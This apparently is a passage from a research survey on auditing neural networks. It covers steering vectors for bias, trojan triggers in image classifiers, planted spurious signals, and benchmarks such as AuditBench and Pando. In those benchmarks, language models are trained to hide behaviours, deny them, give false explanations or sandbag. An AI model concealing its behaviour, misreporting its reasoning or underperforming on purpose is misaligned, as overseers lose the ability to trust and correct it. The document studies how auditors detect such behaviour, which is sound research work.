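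For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender of a loan applicant altered the predicted rate of bad credit by 0.7 percentage points. Steering gave a bias score of 5.1 points, with men rated as worse risks. In the verdict task, changing the dialect of the defendant's words produced a racial difference of 2.9 points in the legal model Saul-7B, while steering produced a difference of 19.7 points.

A larger measurement isn't necessarily more accurate, so Cyberey and colleagues checked the credit result with ordinary inputs. They gave the applicants first names and measured how feminine each name was from US records of how often it goes to girls. Activations for more feminine names scored higher along the gender vector, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. Predicted bad credit fell as names became more feminine, as it did under steering.

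| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

(Negative scores mean that the model rated women as better risks.) This result is much stronger evidence than a steering effect alone, because it shows that the vector detects gender even without steering and that natural variation in gender cues has an effect in the same direction. Evaluation awareness is harder to check this way, because a prompt that looks more like a test usually differs from real use in many other ways.

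The results on race are less settled. Stating the defendant's race made Saul-7B convict Black defendants 14.7 points less often, but steering with a vector made from dialects raised convictions by 19.7 points. A vector from a different dataset raised them by only 4.6 points. The model may respond in opposite ways to dialect and to an explicit mention of race. If so, "sensitivity to race" is too broad a name for what the dialect vector measures.

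Cyberey and colleagues also tested whether steering changed the influence of other variables, such as credit history. Steering changed each variable's share of the variation in the model's output by at most 0.01. But a vector that made every applicant look slightly riskier by the same amount would also leave these shares unchanged, even if it had nothing to do with gender. Their main comparisons include no vectors from unrelated contrasts. Given the GLM-5 result, an auditor would want to know how far such a vector, for example one for bookshelves, moves the same credit scores.

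Testing the model on the names could also provide the missing evidence that it *uses* the gender vector. With λ = 0, the intervention only removes each input's own component along the vector. If this eliminates the gap between masculine and feminine names, but removing unrelated directions with similar variation does not, the model was using the gender vector to produce the gap. If the gap remains, the model is using gender information from elsewhere for this decision, even though steering along the vector can change the outcome.

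### Where the comparison with images holds

A contrast vector is an average difference between real activations, so activations vary along it, at least across the texts used to compute it, whereas ordinary images hardly vary along an adversarial bug. The concern about bugs applies more to optimized vectors, which can point in directions along which ordinary text never varies. Contrast vectors are more prone to confounding, because texts chosen to differ in one property may also differ in faint ones, as with the "No" and "Yes" replies.

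Like gradient ascent on an image, adding a large enough multiple of a contrast vector pushes real features to strengths that ordinary inputs don't produce. An auditor can measure how far steering goes beyond the ordinary range by expressing its strength in standard deviations of natural variation along the vector. An effect that appears within one or two standard deviations is relevant to ordinary behaviour, while one that needs twenty mainly shows how the model responds to activations it never normally produces.

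This work on steering has no counterpart to the fixed-label experiment, in which a second network learned from the perturbations alone. The closest substitute is to check whether a steering vector separates new, labelled texts drawn from a source unlike the original pairs. Passing this test shows that the vector carries information about the concept, but the inverted vectors pass it too, so the test can't predict what adding the vector will do.

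Transfer also means something different for steering vectors. An adversarial image can be fed directly to another classifier, but a vector from one model's activations generally has no meaning in another's, so only the method for making the vector transfers. Luo and colleagues used one method to make anti-sycophancy vectors for several models. Adding the vector raised the score for the correct answer by 0.37 in Qwen3-14B and lowered it by 0.13 in Gemma-3-27B. Subtracting the Gemma vector also lowered the score, so in that model the vector behaved more like a disturbance than like a direction for the concept.

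## Tests on models with known, planted features

Researchers can test an audit tool without first agreeing on what a feature is. They train a model to respond to a chosen pattern, give the tool to someone who doesn't know the pattern, and count how often that person finds it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) explains why the right answer is known in such a test. If only certain parts of the input carry information about the label, an accurate model must be using them, and an explanation that attributes its predictions to other parts is wrong.

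The count means little unless the test also measures how often auditors find the pattern without the tool and how often the tool reports it in models that don't have it.

### Triggers planted in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a learned link between a trigger in the image and a wrong answer. They used three types of trigger, with four of each.

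| Trigger type | Example | How often the trigger produced the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch | A smiley emoji leads to "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| The style of the whole image | A jaguar-like style leads to "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| An object in the photograph | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31–43% |

They compared nine methods that synthesize images, seven from earlier work and two new ones. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. The best result was 49 percent correct, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. If everyone who failed to recognize a trigger guessed at random, about 42 percent of answers came from recognition.

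No method helped people find the style triggers, even though they worked about as reliably as the patch triggers. The object triggers were much weaker, yet some methods revealed them. How strongly a model responds to a feature therefore doesn't determine whether a tool will show it in a form people recognise.

The constraints on the image also mattered. For the same classifier and target class, feature visualization was among the better methods when a small network generated the image, but it failed when the image was built from waves in Fourier space. Visualizing inner neurons linked to the target class worked less well than visualizing the class itself, and Casper and colleagues suggest that many of those neurons had little to do with the trigger.

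They also tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a decision. These methods had an easier task, because they received images that already contained the trigger. Most still struggled to outperform a simple edge detector at locating a patch.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same benchmark. One entry set a new record, but none succeeded on style triggers. Contestants also had to guess four secret object triggers by any method, and two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

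Both of those entries compared the trojaned classifier with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, turned words into directions in the classifier's activation space and measured how sensitive the class score was to each direction. It then listed the words to which the trojaned model was more sensitive than the clean model. Sensitivity alone would have returned many ordinary associations, and the comparison removed most of them. An auditor of a deployed model often has no clean copy for comparison.

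Another team found that maximising the class score tended to hide the planted trigger behind the class's stronger natural features. Faint features would presumably be hidden even more.

### Adversarial changes that people can name

Some of the better methods in the benchmark came from work on adversarial attacks. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, attacked classifiers by changing the internal activations of an image generator instead of changing pixels. The generator produces a patch, and the attack adjusts the generator's activations until the patch makes the classifier give a chosen answer. The adjustment δ minimises

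E[ L( C(A(x, δ)), t ) ] + R(δ),

where A(x, δ) is photograph x with the patch inserted, C is the classifier, t is the target class, L is the loss for that class, and R penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The average covers many photographs, positions and distortions, so a pattern that works in only one image gains little.

These patches tend to contain things a person can describe. When the attack aimed to make the classifier mistake bees for flies, it produced patches with coloured balls. This suggests that the classifier treats a bee with coloured balls as a fly, but the patch might instead work through what Casper and colleagues call "hidden motifs". To check, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55 percent confident that the picture showed a bee to 97 percent confident that it showed a fly.

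This "copy/paste" test improves on reading a synthetic image by eye, because nobody had optimized the traffic light to fool the classifier. But it is only a proof of concept. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects for most attacks and displayed the six of 50 images in which inserting the object most increased the target class's confidence. A photograph of a traffic light also contains faint patterns, so the test shows that the object affects the classifier's output but doesn't show which aspect of the object is responsible.

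The method suits an auditor looking for robust features, but the generator and the penalty make it a poor way to look for non-robust ones.

### Signals that people overlook

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted signals that differed in visibility. They trained X-ray and dog-photo classifiers to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a signal if adding the signal to images of other classes made it predict the linked class more than 85 percent of the time. The rate was below 10 percent for the clean control models.

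When the researchers knew which signal to look for, attribution maps and concept tests could reveal the tag and the stripes, but neither detected the blur well. When the signal was unknown and absent from the images being explained, no method reliably distinguished a faulty model from a clean one.

Attribution maps also marked the tag in models that ignored it, and these false alarms are just as important. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For plain gradients on the X-rays used to estimate age, the similarity was 0.65 for models that relied on the tag and 0.56 for models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, it was 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps matched the ideal slightly better for models that ignored the tag. An auditor who saw only the scores for models that relied on the tag would have thought the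 tool worked.

In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a classifier for use. For faulty models, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. After a warning about possible planted signals, only the group that used concept tests rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

Of these signals, the blur is the most like a non-robust feature, but it isn't one. It greatly changes much of the background, and people miss it mainly because they don't think to look there.

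### Language models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* applies the same design to language models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for one country's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent questions each model, with or without an extra tool, and makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess describes the behaviour. The table shows the success rate without a tool, with one steering tool, and with the three best tools.

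| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Forcing the opening words of replies | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools only change how the auditor questions the model, and they use a second model to write many varied prompts. Without that second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

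Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often confessed to misbehaviours they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. So a vector can change what a model says about itself without making those statements more accurate. A different steering vector, made from prompts that draw out confessions, was one of the two best tools that use a model's internals, and it beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

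White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped mainly on the easiest models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, nine of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

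A single success can also mislead. On one model that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from one in 16 runs to eight. Forcing the opening words of the model's replies, which requires no access to the activations, raised them to 15.

Human auditors have played similar games. According to *AuditBench*, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, but questioning alone wasn't enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

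### Separating the tool from the questioning

A tool may seem to work only because the auditor could have got the answer by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small language models. Each makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a planted rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explain their rule truthfully, some give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining it.

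Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√( I / 2 ),

where I is the information, in nats, that the tool adds about the model's answer beyond the questions, replies and explanation. If a truthful explanation already gives away the rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

In the experiment, an AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted the others. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

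| Extra information | No explanation training | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

The logit lens, which Billa used, reads out a model's earlier layers. The gradient-based tools added about three to five points, and the other tools that read the models' internals added almost nothing.

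To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each tool gave the facts. Whether a fact was part of the planted rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only 2 percent of the variation in logit-lens scores, which depended far more on the particular fact, regardless of the rule. In Harding's terms, the logit lens detected information that the model carried, while gradients detected what the model used.

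This is the best evidence for gradients as an audit tool. But it concerns ten facts written in plain language, so it doesn't show that gradients are equally good at finding a faint pattern among thousands of pixels.

### Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to read

The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the success of each of the four tools they tested varied widely with the training method. One of these tools was steering along the average difference in activations between the trained model and its original.

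Models that had acquired the quirk during ordinary later training were usually among the hardest to read. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Natural behaviours also develop during broad training, so high scores on narrowly trained models probably overstate what these tools can do.

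The error can go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The logit lens's poor results in the table above may therefore be partly due to damaged models, although the evidence is only a correlation.

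In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that had arisen naturally rather than been planted, and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters originally called "max" and "min". An AI predictor read the conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools tested (activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words) improved its predictions, though all three kinds had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours. The researchers left out steering because a predictor that could intervene might simply run the experiment.

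The contrast is suggestive, but the tests differed in their task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. Finding a hidden quirk requires coming up with a good hypothesis, whereas this predictor already had one and had to determine whether it was true. The verbal descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but they included a causal link between the two for only 0.6 percent of the successful edits.

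### A test with an imperceptible feature

None of these benchmarks plants a feature that people can't see and that helps a model get the right answer. Casper and colleagues chose visible triggers because they wanted to test tools meant for people, and they point to a separate benchmark for invisible ones. But even an invisible trigger differs from a non-robust feature, because it overrides the rest of the image to produce a wrong answer, while a non-robust feature is one piece of evidence among many for the right answer.

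A suitable test would use three groups of image classifiers. In the first group's training images, a faint pattern would predict the label moderately well, alongside the visible content. In the second, the same pattern would be equally common but unrelated to the label, and in the third it would be absent. Each group would need several networks trained from different seeds, and the auditors wouldn't know which network came from which group.

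Networks would very likely learn the pattern. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) shows that they readily learn imperceptible synthetic patterns that correlate with the label. The researchers could confirm this with a check from *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), adding the pattern for the right class, a wrong class or a random class to test images. With ten classes, a network that relied only on the pattern would have 100, 0 and 10 percent accuracy, respectively. A network that also used the visible content would show smaller differences, and their size would measure how much it relied on the pattern.

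People couldn't pick the answer from eight pictures, so scoring would have to be numerical. An auditor would submit a direction in pixel space, and the researchers would compute its cosine similarity with the planted pattern. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.2 would be clear evidence that the auditor had found the pattern. The auditor would also have to say whether the direction predicts the label on ordinary images, and would lose points for reporting the pattern in the second and third groups.

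If Ilyas and colleagues are right, gradients should contain the planted pattern in the first group but not in the others, and networks trained from different seeds should share it. Repeating the fixed-label experiment with the first group should pass the pattern to a new network, and researchers could measure this transfer directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. Visualizations that penalize fine detail should miss the pattern, and adversarial training with a budget larger than the pattern should remove it.

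Nakkiran, and Crawford and colleagues, would expect the same result in the first group. In all three groups, they would also expect attacks to find directions that are unrelated to the planted pattern and affect only one network. These directions should account for a larger share of successful attacks when the budget is small. An auditor who relied on gradients would then report many false positives, but comparing networks trained from different seeds should remove most of them.

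If Li and colleagues are right, a supervised network should learn the pattern, but contrastive, masked-image and diffusion networks trained on the same images should mostly lose it. Finding that they kept it would be evidence against the claim that such features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

If the superposition account is right, the search should return the planted pattern mixed with parts of other features whose directions overlap with it. The result should become more similar to the planted pattern as the network gets wider and the overlaps shrink. Ilyas and colleagues' account gives no particular reason to expect this, so varying the width would help distinguish the two accounts.

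A single planted pattern would still be simpler than what networks probably learn from photographs. There, a non-robust feature may combine many weak pieces of evidence, as in Goh's first construction. If a network adds up 100 equally weak, mutually orthogonal patterns, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each. Researchers could spread the same total evidence over one, ten and 100 patterns, and record how quickly the auditors' success falls.
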